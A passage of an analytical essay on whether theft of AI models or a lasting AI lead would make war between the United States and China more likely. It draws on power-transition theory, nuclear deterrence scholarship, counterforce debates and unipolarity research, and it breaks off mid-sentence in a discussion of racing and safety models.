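Germany's fear about land power led to the war. Doran argues that Germany's share of the great powers' total strength peaked in the decade before 1914, even though its economy was still growing fast. A smaller rival can reduce a country's share by growing faster. Suppose Germany has 100 units of power and grows at 3 per cent a year, while Russia has 30 and grows at 6 per cent. After ten years Germany has gained 34 units and Russia only 24, but Germany's share of their combined power has fallen from 77 to 71 per cent. In Doran's account, Germany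 could wait for more influence as long as it expected to keep rising, and became dangerous when that expectation suddenly failed.

His critics, including the historian Paul Kennedy, thought that Germany was still rising and that people at the time greatly overrated Russia. But a German general who believed Russia was rising had the same reason to fight early even if he was wrong.

### Did the race cause the war?

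Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), the classic account of how the two countries became enemies, gives great weight to Germany's faster economic growth. Kennedy argues that the two governments went to war essentially because Britain wanted to preserve the existing order and Germany was taking steps to change it. He treats the fleet as part of a larger challenge, and his view is close to Organski's theory.

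Later historians of the Royal Navy have questioned how much Germany mattered to British planning. Jon Sumida called the German challenge only "one of several major concerns". According to 1914-1918-online, too, the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia, protecting a worldwide empire, and cost until well after 1906. Historians of Germany still tend to take Tirpitz's challenge seriously. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since a threat can be real before its target notices it, and Britain had certainly noticed this one by 1909.

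Others put less weight on the ships. Padfield, in *The Great Naval Race*, blames personalities, above all Wilhelm's. The Churchill Archives Centre points out that Anglo-German relations had improved considerably by 1913, even though both countries kept building warships. If the race had been leading directly to war, we would expect relations to have worsened.

The case for an indirect effect is stronger. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914 but left both countries hostile and distrustful. Losing the race added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world, which made them readier to take risks in July 1914. The race also influenced Britain's decision to fight when Germany invaded Belgium and France. This is plausible, though Russia's growth would probably have frightened German leaders even without Germany's naval build-up.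 The indirect effect also counts against the view that a large lead is always safe, since Britain clearly won the naval race and Germany still gambled on a land war.

### Battleships and model weights

Britain answered the German navy laws by building more ships, which it could do because it had more money and more shipyards than Germany. The nearest equivalent in AI is having more chips. A leader with that advantage can respond to a theft by building the next model, and needn't attack anyone to stay ahead. Staying ahead this way would be much harder if the thief had more chips.

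Battleships were also easy to count. Germany published its building programme in its laws, and British attachés, officers posted to the Berlin embassy, could report on shipyards and launches. A review of Seligmann's *Spies in Uniform* in Reviews in History credits him with showing that the attachés were credible and accurate. Britain still got the numbers badly wrong in 1909. A government that suspected the theft of an AI model would have far less evidence, and an exaggerated estimate might take much longer to correct.

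The slow pace of shipbuilding also gave both sides time. Tirpitz learned in early 1905 that Britain was planning a new class of battleship, but Germany launched its first dreadnoughts only in 1908. Even with a perfect set of stolen plans, he would have had to wait for steel, guns and dockyards. Stolen model weights are closer to a stolen ship than to stolen plans, although the thief still needs chips to run them. Because the thief can have a working model before the leader notices the theft, it may avoid most of Tirpitz's danger zone and be in danger only once the leader finds out.

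A stolen model loses its value much faster than a battleship did. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, wasn't outdated until 1914, when newer and larger types had replaced it. A single theft is therefore more like gaining one good ship that the thief can't yet replace than gaining a new fleet.

Counting battleships also turned out to be a poor guide to how much harm each country could do the other. The German battle fleet fought one major battle, at Jutland in 1916, and never seriously threatened British control of the sea. German submarines, which hardly figured in the race, endangered Britain's food supply. If the same is true of AI, the state with the best model may not be the one that finds the most damaging use for AI.

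## Do nuclear weapons break the link between parity and war?

Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its rival's armed forces before it could destroy the rival's cities. British governments worried about German battleships because only their own fleet stood between those ships and the British coast. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons had removed the need to win first, so that a country whose army had lost every battle could still destroy the winner's capital.

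A weaker state with nuclear weapons can deter its rival without matching it, as long as it has a secure second strike, meaning it can still retaliate with those weapons after absorbing a first attack. In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that matching an enemy's weapons doesn't provide this ability, since one obsolete bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles. Suppose one country keeps 1,000 warheads at ten bases and another keeps 50 on submarines that nobody can find. Ten well-aimed missiles could disarm the first country, so the second has the better deterrent.

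*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, quotes Waltz's view that if no state can be confident of disarming another, "force comparisons are irrelevant". Scholars call the theory built on this idea the nuclear revolution. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace. Robert Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), expected peace between the superpowers and few crises, with outcomes that didn't closely follow the nuclear or conventional balance.

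In Powell's bargaining model, a war is worth p − c to the challenger, where p is its chance of winning and c is its losses from fighting, as a fraction of the value of what is in dispute. If the losses from a nuclear war would exceed that value, c is greater than 1, and the challenger shouldn't start the war even if it is certain to win. In that case, parity is no more dangerous than preponderance.

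Nuclear states still compete over relative strength, which they should have stopped doing if it no longer mattered. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that offer political and strategic reasons why the competition continues and predict a much grimmer future than Jervis did. The review also finds, in parts of these books, some forces that could restrain the competition.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

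James Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, compares conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction. A strong wrestler can throw a weak one even if he cares less about winning. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk gets its way.

Suppose that winning a crisis is worth v to a government, a nuclear war would cost it N, and standing firm carries a risk r of nuclear war. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r) × v − r × N, while backing down is worth nothing. The highest risk worth running is

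r = v ÷ (v + N).

If N is 100 for both sides, a government that values the prize at 1 will accept a risk of about 1 per cent, and one that values it at 5 will accept nearly 5 per cent. The formula does not include either side's conventional forces or GDP.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a great-power ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads haven't made it give up its weapons. The example isn't conclusive, because nobody invaded North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, and it could have bombarded Seoul even without nuclear weapons.

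An auction can still end in disaster, especially if both sides care intensely about the prize. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised that if the West was losing, President Kennedy should launch a limited nuclear strike on Soviet territory to show that he was serious. Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* points out that the Soviets might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a full-scale attack.

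If the United States and China fight, it will most likely be over Taiwan. If Beijing cares more about the island than Washington does, it has an advantage in a nuclear crisis whether or not it has stolen an AI model. But military strength still matters before a crisis becomes nuclear. Fearon thinks AI could help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

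### Do power transitions still matter?

Organski and Kugler didn't accept that nuclear arms had suspended power transitions. Kugler and Zagare (1990) develop this position in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* and trace the opposing view to Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the destructiveness of nuclear war would keep the peace as long as states were committed to retaliating. In Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito's later mathematical version, each country has a level of damage it won't risk. Once each can do that much damage to the other, neither attacks, and larger arsenals only make peace more secure. The danger comes earlier, while one or both countries still can't retaliate heavily enough. Intriligator and Brito thought the superpowers left this stage in about 1974.

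Kugler and Zagare ask why the Soviet Union didn't destroy China's arsenal while it was still small. China couldn't yet retaliate on a large scale, and after the Korean War it couldn't count on American help. They think luck is the most compelling answer Brodie's followers can give.

Their own theory assumes that leaders compare what they would gain or lose from a war with the alternative, even when the absolute losses would be enormous. Under that assumption, parity during a transition can lead to either war or peace. By Organski and Kugler's count, only half of the transitions among major powers led to a major war. In this theory the approach to parity is fairly safe, which would explain, without reference to nuclear weapons, why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other during the Cold War.

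Kugler and Zagare argue that leaders care about small advantages. They note that every American president since Kennedy had worried about missile gaps or similar weaknesses, and that Mikhail Gorbachev strongly opposed Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. But building more missiles to avoid falling behind is very different from starting a nuclear war to get ahead, because a leader whose cities are in ruins gains little if the enemy's are worse.

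Kugler and Zagare admitted that they had only indirect evidence about what happens after a challenger overtakes the leader, because no challenger had yet done so in the nuclear age. China has since passed the United States in GDP adjusted for local prices, and no war has followed. That counts a little against the theory, although China is still well behind on other measures and overtaking can take decades.

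Kugler, Organski and Fox argued in *Deterrence and the arms race* (1980) that nobody can show directly that deterrence works, and that researchers should instead check whether the conditions it needs are present. Their own theory has the same problem, because it and deterrence can explain the long peace equally well.

### How a factor of 2.7 million disappeared

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested statistically how nuclear weapons affect conflict between pairs of states. If only one state had them, disputes and wars were more likely. If both had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. Scholars call this pattern the stability–instability paradox. Two states that are confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a small scale.

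According to *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. By that estimate, if an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1 per cent chance of war each year, a nuclear pair would fight about once every 270 million years.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with the original data and code and traced the figure to a computational error. Their own results, which they published in full in the 2015 article, were much less dramatic:

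| | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| War, both states nuclear | Far less likely | No significant difference |
| Low-level conflict, both states nuclear | More risk-taking | No significant difference |
| War, one state nuclear | More likely | No more likely |
| Low-level conflict, one state nuclear | More likely | More likely |

Bell and Miller suggest that nuclear states have other reasons to avoid war with each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers is extremely costly. They also concede that nuclear weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

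A finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect, because few pairs of nuclear states exist and wars are rare. Suppose 30 pairs of nuclear states have each existed for 40 years, and each pair would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of war per year without nuclear weapons. Even if the weapons had no effect, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of no wars at all. So a peaceful record wouldn't prove that deterrence works, and a single war could greatly change the estimate.

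Later studies disagree about the smaller effects too. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses Bell and Miller's data and finds that nuclear states are less likely to be the target of disputes, but that the evidence that the weapons embolden their owners is less robust than Bell and Miller claimed. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, which a study of direct clashes alone would miss.

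Counting who has nuclear weapons also leaves out whether the weapons would survive an attack. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If the model is right, AI that threatened a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might make conventional clashes more frightening and therefore rarer, but the clashes that still occurred might be more likely to turn nuclear.

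Survivability also seems to matter more than numbers in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig reported that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins recalculates the uncertainty in that estimate, and the effect is no longer statistically significant. Higgins finds a more consistent link between winning and having an arsenal that can survive an attack, as Waltz would have predicted, but calls the result tentative because nuclear crises are rare.

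### The fighting of 1969 and 1999

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. Soviet officials then hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, but the two governments opened talks that autumn. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier, and its arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one.

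Moscow couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, which may help explain its restraint. But a Soviet invasion would also have faced a huge army in a country too large to occupy, a good reason for caution even without nuclear weapons. China, the weaker state, started the fighting, which it wouldn't be expected to do if a strong rival's nuclear arsenal deterred all attacks.

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India attacked them with artillery and aircraft but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. E-International Relations' *At The Brink of Nuclear War* notes that people have called the conflict the closest the world has come to nuclear war since the Cuban missile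 crisis.

Nuclear weapons didn't prevent the fighting at Kargil. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) thinks they are the most compelling explanation for why the fighting stayed limited. Indian leaders also wanted foreign sympathy, which they would have risked by invading Pakistan. Pakistan may have hoped that its new weapons would stop India from hitting back hard, but Bell and Miller find no evidence that states regularly use nuclear weapons in this way against stronger opponents.

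A conventional war between nuclear states could escalate by accident, and parity may make this more likely. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for false alarms, misread maps or attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In his model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n ÷ [n + α ÷ (p(1 − p))],

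where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n is the rate at which nuclear accidents happen during the fighting, and α sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means. The table uses invented yearly rates of α = 1 and n = 0.1.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Average length of war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 months | 2.4% |
| 70% | 2.5 months | 2.1% |
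| 80% | 1.9 months | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.1 months | 0.9% |

An even fight is nearly three times as likely to end in a nuclear exchange as a very uneven one. That added risk means parity can deter both sides from fighting, but it also makes any war that does start more dangerous. Schram adds that leaders may respond by trying to win very quickly, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. If a stolen AI model evened up the conventional balance around Taiwan, it might therefore make war there less likely, but worse if it did happen.

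### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

All of this assumes that retaliation is possible. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that retaliation was becoming less certain. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) States protect their arsenals by putting missiles in hardened silos or hiding them, but more accurate missiles make silos easier to destroy and better sensors make mobile weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press saw this as a long trend that began before modern AI.

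AI could push the trend further. Submarines leave only faint traces in a noisy ocean, but software might detect them by combining readings from thousands of sensors. Missile trucks have to move along roads, where a system that analysed satellite images fast enough could track them. Hackers with a powerful model might also break into the command system and block the order to retaliate.

Finding most of a rival's nuclear weapons isn't enough to prevent retaliation. In this table, the victim has 100 weapons with one warhead each, and the attacker's chance of destroying one doesn't depend on whether it destroys the others. The last column adds missile defences that stop 80 per cent of the warheads the victim can still launch.

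| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none lands, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

Missile defences that could never stop a full attack become far more useful when only a few missiles are left. Still, an attacker in the third row has an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city, and that chance would rise to 70 per cent if the victim had 600 weapons instead of 100. Building more weapons is therefore an effective response, as long as there is time.

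The calculation leaves out cyberattacks on command systems, which are the most worrying of these routes because they could disable many weapons at once. But these attacks don't destroy the weapons, and Fearon expects the victim to restore its communications eventually. The attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

### Why Fearon doubts it

Fearon's main objection to a disarming strike is that nobody can rehearse it. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt, against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at once. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on guesses about things its designers had never observed. Fearon doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

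The defender also has many cheap ways to make the attacker's job harder. If it builds four decoy launchers for every real one, the attacker has to tell them apart or hit five times as many targets. Generals can choose launch sites and routes at random, so no computer can predict them from past behaviour. Engineers can cut command systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables that hackers can't read. Submarines could patrol inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or China's Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of an enemy's navy.

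Even a perfect missile shield would leave a country open to nuclear attack, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon points to drug smuggling as a sign of how hard it would be to keep small bombs out of a large country. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. IAPS also doubts that even superintelligence could neutralise a whole arsenal. It thinks that an attempt to jam missile launchers with tiny drones, for example, might leave dozens of warheads working.

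These are strong reasons not to attempt a disarming strike, and Fearon may disagree with Lieber and Press less than it seems. Arsenals can become easier to attack each year even if no government is willing to risk its cities by attacking one. The disagreement matters more for small arsenals. North Korea, for example, has far fewer weapons than China and less territory to hide them in.

The inability to test a disarming strike is less reassuring for the country that fears one, because it can't test whether its weapons would survive. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will go first. He also accepts that states might react to better AI by building more weapons,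 which would bring its own dangers. A government could also let local commanders launch without orders from the capital, which would make a disarming strike harder and an accident more likely.

### What changes if the model leaks?

If only the United States has a model that can put second-strike forces at risk, only China has to worry about its deterrent. Once China has a copy, the effect on both deterrents depends on whether the model is more useful for finding nuclear weapons or for hiding them.

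| Who has the model | More useful for finding weapons | More useful for hiding weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | China's deterrent is weaker | America's deterrent is stronger |
| Both | Both deterrents are weaker | Both deterrents are stronger |

The bottom left cell is the dangerous one because the two countries have equal AI, yet each has more reason to fear a first strike than if neither had the model. Wohlstetter's warning about matching weapons also applies to AI, because having the same model as a rival doesn't make a country's own submarines harder to find.

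A state that stole an AI model would probably benefit more in defence than in attack, at least at first. Tracking submarines across an ocean takes sensors, satellites and ships, and intercepting missiles takes interceptors, none of which come with the model's weights. China could use a stolen model much sooner to plan patrol routes, design decoys and look for flaws in its own command system. It could test that system against the same model that American hackers might use to attack it. If so, a theft could partly restore a deterrent that the American advantage in AI had weakened, which would remove one of China's reasons to strike first.

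Cyberattack is the exception, because a small team could use the stolen copy of the model against American command systems without any new hardware. Washington would have to assume that the thief might find the same flaws its own experts could find with the model. Repairing a nuclear command system takes time, since a mistake could be disastrous. The weeks after Washington discovers a theft might therefore be the most dangerous, especially if a crisis were already under way.

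The benefit to China's deterrent would also last only until the next big American advance. A decoy that fools today's model might fail against next year's, though strict separation from outside networks would probably stay useful for longer. China would gain most from repairs that don't depend on having the latest model.

If American leaders didn't know about the theft, they might believe they could still threaten China's arsenal and so take greater risks in a crisis. China could correct them by revealing its improved defences, but that might expose the theft.

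## Would a lasting democratic lead in AI keep the peace?

Some leading figures in the AI industry want democracies to get so far ahead in AI that China cannot challenge them. If democracies did, China would never reach parity with them, and the dangers of a close contest would not arise. Political scientists argued about a similar situation after the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

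### The case for a single great power

In the 1990s most scholars expected this American predominance to be short and turbulent. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity, meaning a world with only one great power, was durable and peaceful. Great powers had often fought over which of them should lead, but Wohlforth thought the American advantage was so large that no state could hope to win such a contest, so none would start one. He expected weaker states to side with Washington because opposing it would leave them worse off.

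A large lead should also prevent the miscalculations that Blainey blamed for wars, because a much weaker state would not expect to win. Wohlforth applies the same argument to quarrels among lesser states. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), quotes him as saying that once the sole great power takes sides, "there can be little doubt about which party will prevail."

Wohlforth's argument depended on the United States staying involved abroad, and he thought its withdrawal was the main threat to the arrangement. He made weaker claims about quarrels between regional powers, or between a strong and a weak state when Washington had no close ties to the weak one. He also had in mind a lead in every basic element of power for decades, while an AI lead would cover only one.

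### Wars against the weak

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, agreed that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. But he set out to explain why the United States had still been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

He divides the other states by whether they can deter the sole great power. Those that can, which he calls major powers, include every other nuclear-armed state, among them China, Russia and North Korea. They can usually risk getting along with the United States because their survival is safe either way. Minor powers lack that security. Most of them accommodate the United States too, but a minor power on bad terms with one of America's regional allies may not trust the United States, and with only one great power, it can't find another to protect it. It therefore has to arm itself, ideally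 with nuclear weapons. The United States would like to stop it before it succeeds, which may lead to a preventive war.

War can also start when a minor power tries for a small gain and misjudges what the United States will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 convinced that the United States would not oppose him. After his defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented that Iraq no longer had the Soviet Union as a patron. Serbia's leaders made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999.

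Neither government can have doubted that the United States was far stronger. They misread its intentions, and a large lead does not make intentions clearer. Monteiro thinks it makes them harder to read, because a state without rivals has few constraints on what it does next. North Korea avoided openly rushing to build a nuclear weapon in the 1990s, but in Monteiro's account it hurried to get one after the United States began overthrowing hostile governments in late 2001.

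His main statistics compare three periods. A great-power year is one great power in one year, so 1900, with eight great powers, counts as eight. The last row is recalculated from his figures.

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–89, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power, per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
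| The same wars, per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Monteiro concludes from the first two rows that unipolarity is the most war-prone arrangement of the three. But the result depends heavily on whether wars are counted per great power or for the whole world. A typical great power did go to war much more often after 1990. Across the world as a whole, such wars began more often than during the Cold War but less often than before 1945. Four wars in 22 years is also a very small sample, and Monteiro himself says the period is too short for a proper test.

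Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's measures were a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, or any given person's chance of dying in organised violence. He also conceded two gaps in his original argument. American power alone couldn't explain why the major powers rarely fought, since Washington also had to choose to protect important regions, and he had said nothing definite about wars involving minor powers.

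Both sets of figures can be right. A world with one great power may be quite safe for most people even if that power is often at war. Wohlforth wrote ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so his claim about the most peaceful period ever covers only the years up to that point. The peace among great powers is also partly a result of how unipolarity is defined. Monteiro treats a serious competitor as a sign that unipolarity is already ending, so a war between great powers could never count against unipolarity.

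Having a democracy as the strongest state did not help much either. Monteiro finds the American record puzzling because many scholars think democracies settle disputes more peacefully and fight shorter wars.

Monteiro's distinction between major and minor powers implies that China would be less likely to accept a more decisive American lead in AI. In his theory, China can live with American dominance because its nuclear weapons protect it. China would remain secure under an AI lead that left those weapons intact, but it could still resist American demands. A lead that made the weapons useless, which Fearon doubts is possible, would put China in the position of Iraq or North Korea, with strong reasons to arm and no protector.

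### The plans for an AI lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union ended. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman quote both men as advocates of an American race.

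Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), whose claim about fielding new models in weeks Ding disputed, says the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington acts now. With that lead, China could not match a major American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

| | Lead sought | Means | How it is supposed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Robust military superiority | A coalition that keeps chips from its rivals and shares AI's benefits with its supporters | Rivals do better by joining than by fighting |
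| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A decisive military advantage | An American effort like the Manhattan Project | Authoritarian states can't threaten democracies |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Tighter chip controls, curbs on distillation, exports of American AI | Deterrence, and leverage over Beijing |

Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself. A commanding position would attract allies, which would enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries that sets the rules for it. China would have more reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade, and democracies would have time to settle those rules before China had comparable systems. In the alternative Anthropic describes, China is only a few months behind but puts its models to use faster and so gains more from them.

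If the current lag is six to eight months, the plan would have to increase it by at least half, and might have to quadruple it, to achieve such a lead. The paper's best evidence is about chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and another that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Those figures make a growing lead plausible, but they don't show how many months of capability the extra chips would add. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories have kept close partly through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, all of which Washington has so far struggled to stop.

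Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and the policies would hold back the companies that make them, keep those companies from learning from Anthropic's models, and help American firms sell abroad. This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to estimates from people with less at stake.

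In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing down the AI frontier in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That is compatible with wanting a lead, because a country that is ahead can slow down without immediately falling behind. If American laboratories halved their pace while Chinese ones kept up the old American pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a 24-month lead would last four years. But a leader that slows down alone shrinks its lead, so it can't also count on that lead to deter China indefinitely. It could do both only if China slowed down too or had too few chips to catch up.

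### Would the attempt provoke an attack?

Critics mainly object that China would try to prevent such a lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive should expect China to try to stop an American project, since such a system would have to threaten China's nuclear deterrent. Mutual assured AI malfunction rests on the same fear. China might use hackers or conventional missiles to attack the project's data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would not answer such a limited strike with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also think talk of an eternal 1991 gives Beijing good reason to worry.

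In their view, a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rival hadn't understood the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if the rival still thought it might win. A rival that hadn't understood the stakes would undermine the reason for racing, which is that the rival is racing too. Hiding progress is unlikely to work for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. A rival that still thought it might win would have to be close behind, which rules out the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants. A government two months behind has some hope of catching up, while one that is two years behind and losing ground has less to lose from sabotage.

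They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative values are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

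2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever p is greater than one in nine.

Whether each side races depends mostly on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, each would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a country that races alone to risk war, loss of control of its AI, and the end of its own democracy, since whoever controlled such a system could dominate fellow citizens as easily as foreigners. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would presumably set it much higher. The disagreement is therefore more about how much America would gain from winning than about whether China can be trusted.

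Another of their examples shows how a government could reasonably choose to race. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers both outcomes equally terrible. Racing then looks better. But if racing also carried a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would rise to about 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and holding back would be safer.

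The argument about provocation is strongest against plans that aim openly at dominance. Katzke and Futerman themselves say a country can preserve a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic's plan falls somewhere between these two approaches. The company says the contest has no finish line and that it hopes for peaceful relations with China. But it expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, along with an American advantage it calls overwhelming. A Chinese planner could easily read that as a bid for dominance.

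### Can a dominant state promise restraint?

If the United States is going to be far ahead anyway, it could try to convince China that it won't abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's existence, even with AI that would make this easy, and call such a threat "trampling". They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid a preventive war, but don't claim that it is the best one.

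One kind of commitment works by attaching a penalty to breaking a promise. A president could publicly promise that America would never use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating China and lose only 10 from the damage to its reputation. It would make the promise and break it once it was strong enough, so China would learn nothing about the government's intentions from the promise.

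Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power shift problem, because the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Even a large sum put up as a guarantee could look trivial if AI had made the country vastly richer.

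Intentions can also change (the "type shift problem"). China may believe the current US president but still worry that the next one will have different intentions, or that overwhelming power will change the current one's. In Monteiro's account, minor powers have the same worry about the United States today.

Another kind of commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes trampling difficult or impossible, so it matters less who is in office. Few such guarantees are ready to use. Washington could start now on measures such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and new rules on who may use them and who may authorise war. Patell and Guest also discuss escrow arrangements, "active shields" and capabilities that degrade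 automatically, but regard these as speculative, partly because some of the technology doesn't exist.

American restraint looks more practical if China has doubts about the threat. Beijing may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether America is about to get one, and whether America would use it to trample China. If Beijing thinks each of these is 50 per cent likely given the ones before, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. A promise of restraint that China only half believes might cut the chance of America using its advantage this way from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance of all three to about 6 per cent. That could be enough to make a preventive war seem not worth the risk. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up. In the hardest case, where everyone knows that only America will have the technology, Patell and Guest think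 credible restraint would require a great deal of policy work as well as technical breakthroughs.

Restraint is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan for a lead. Anthropic wants the American advantage to give Washington leverage over Beijing, which depends on China believing that America might use that advantage. Washington could try to make threats over trade while reassuring Beijing about its survival, but a worried government may not separate the two.

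Companies can also undo a government's reassurances. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the program as a sign of the American state's power. Beijing might read a company's paper about a commanding lead the same way, whatever the White House says.

### Does a bigger lead buy safety?

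Advocates of a lead also say it would let laboratories take their time. Anthropic warns that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. An unsafe system could then cause a disaster that hurts both countries.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the research organisation GovAI, tests this reasoning with a mathematical model. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state can wait, try to use a powerful version it barely understands, or try to use a weaker, safer one. A disaster lowers both sides' utility by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's utility by e, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between them.

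Whether a gap in AI capability is safer than parity depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or if that state has little chance of success even with unsafe shortcuts, it avoids them, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the state is fairly capable, it risks using technology it doesn't understand. The danger then falls when it catches up, because it can reach the same performance more safely.

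A simplified, single-attempt version, which is not in the draft, shows why. The laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it gambles, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Gambling is worth it when

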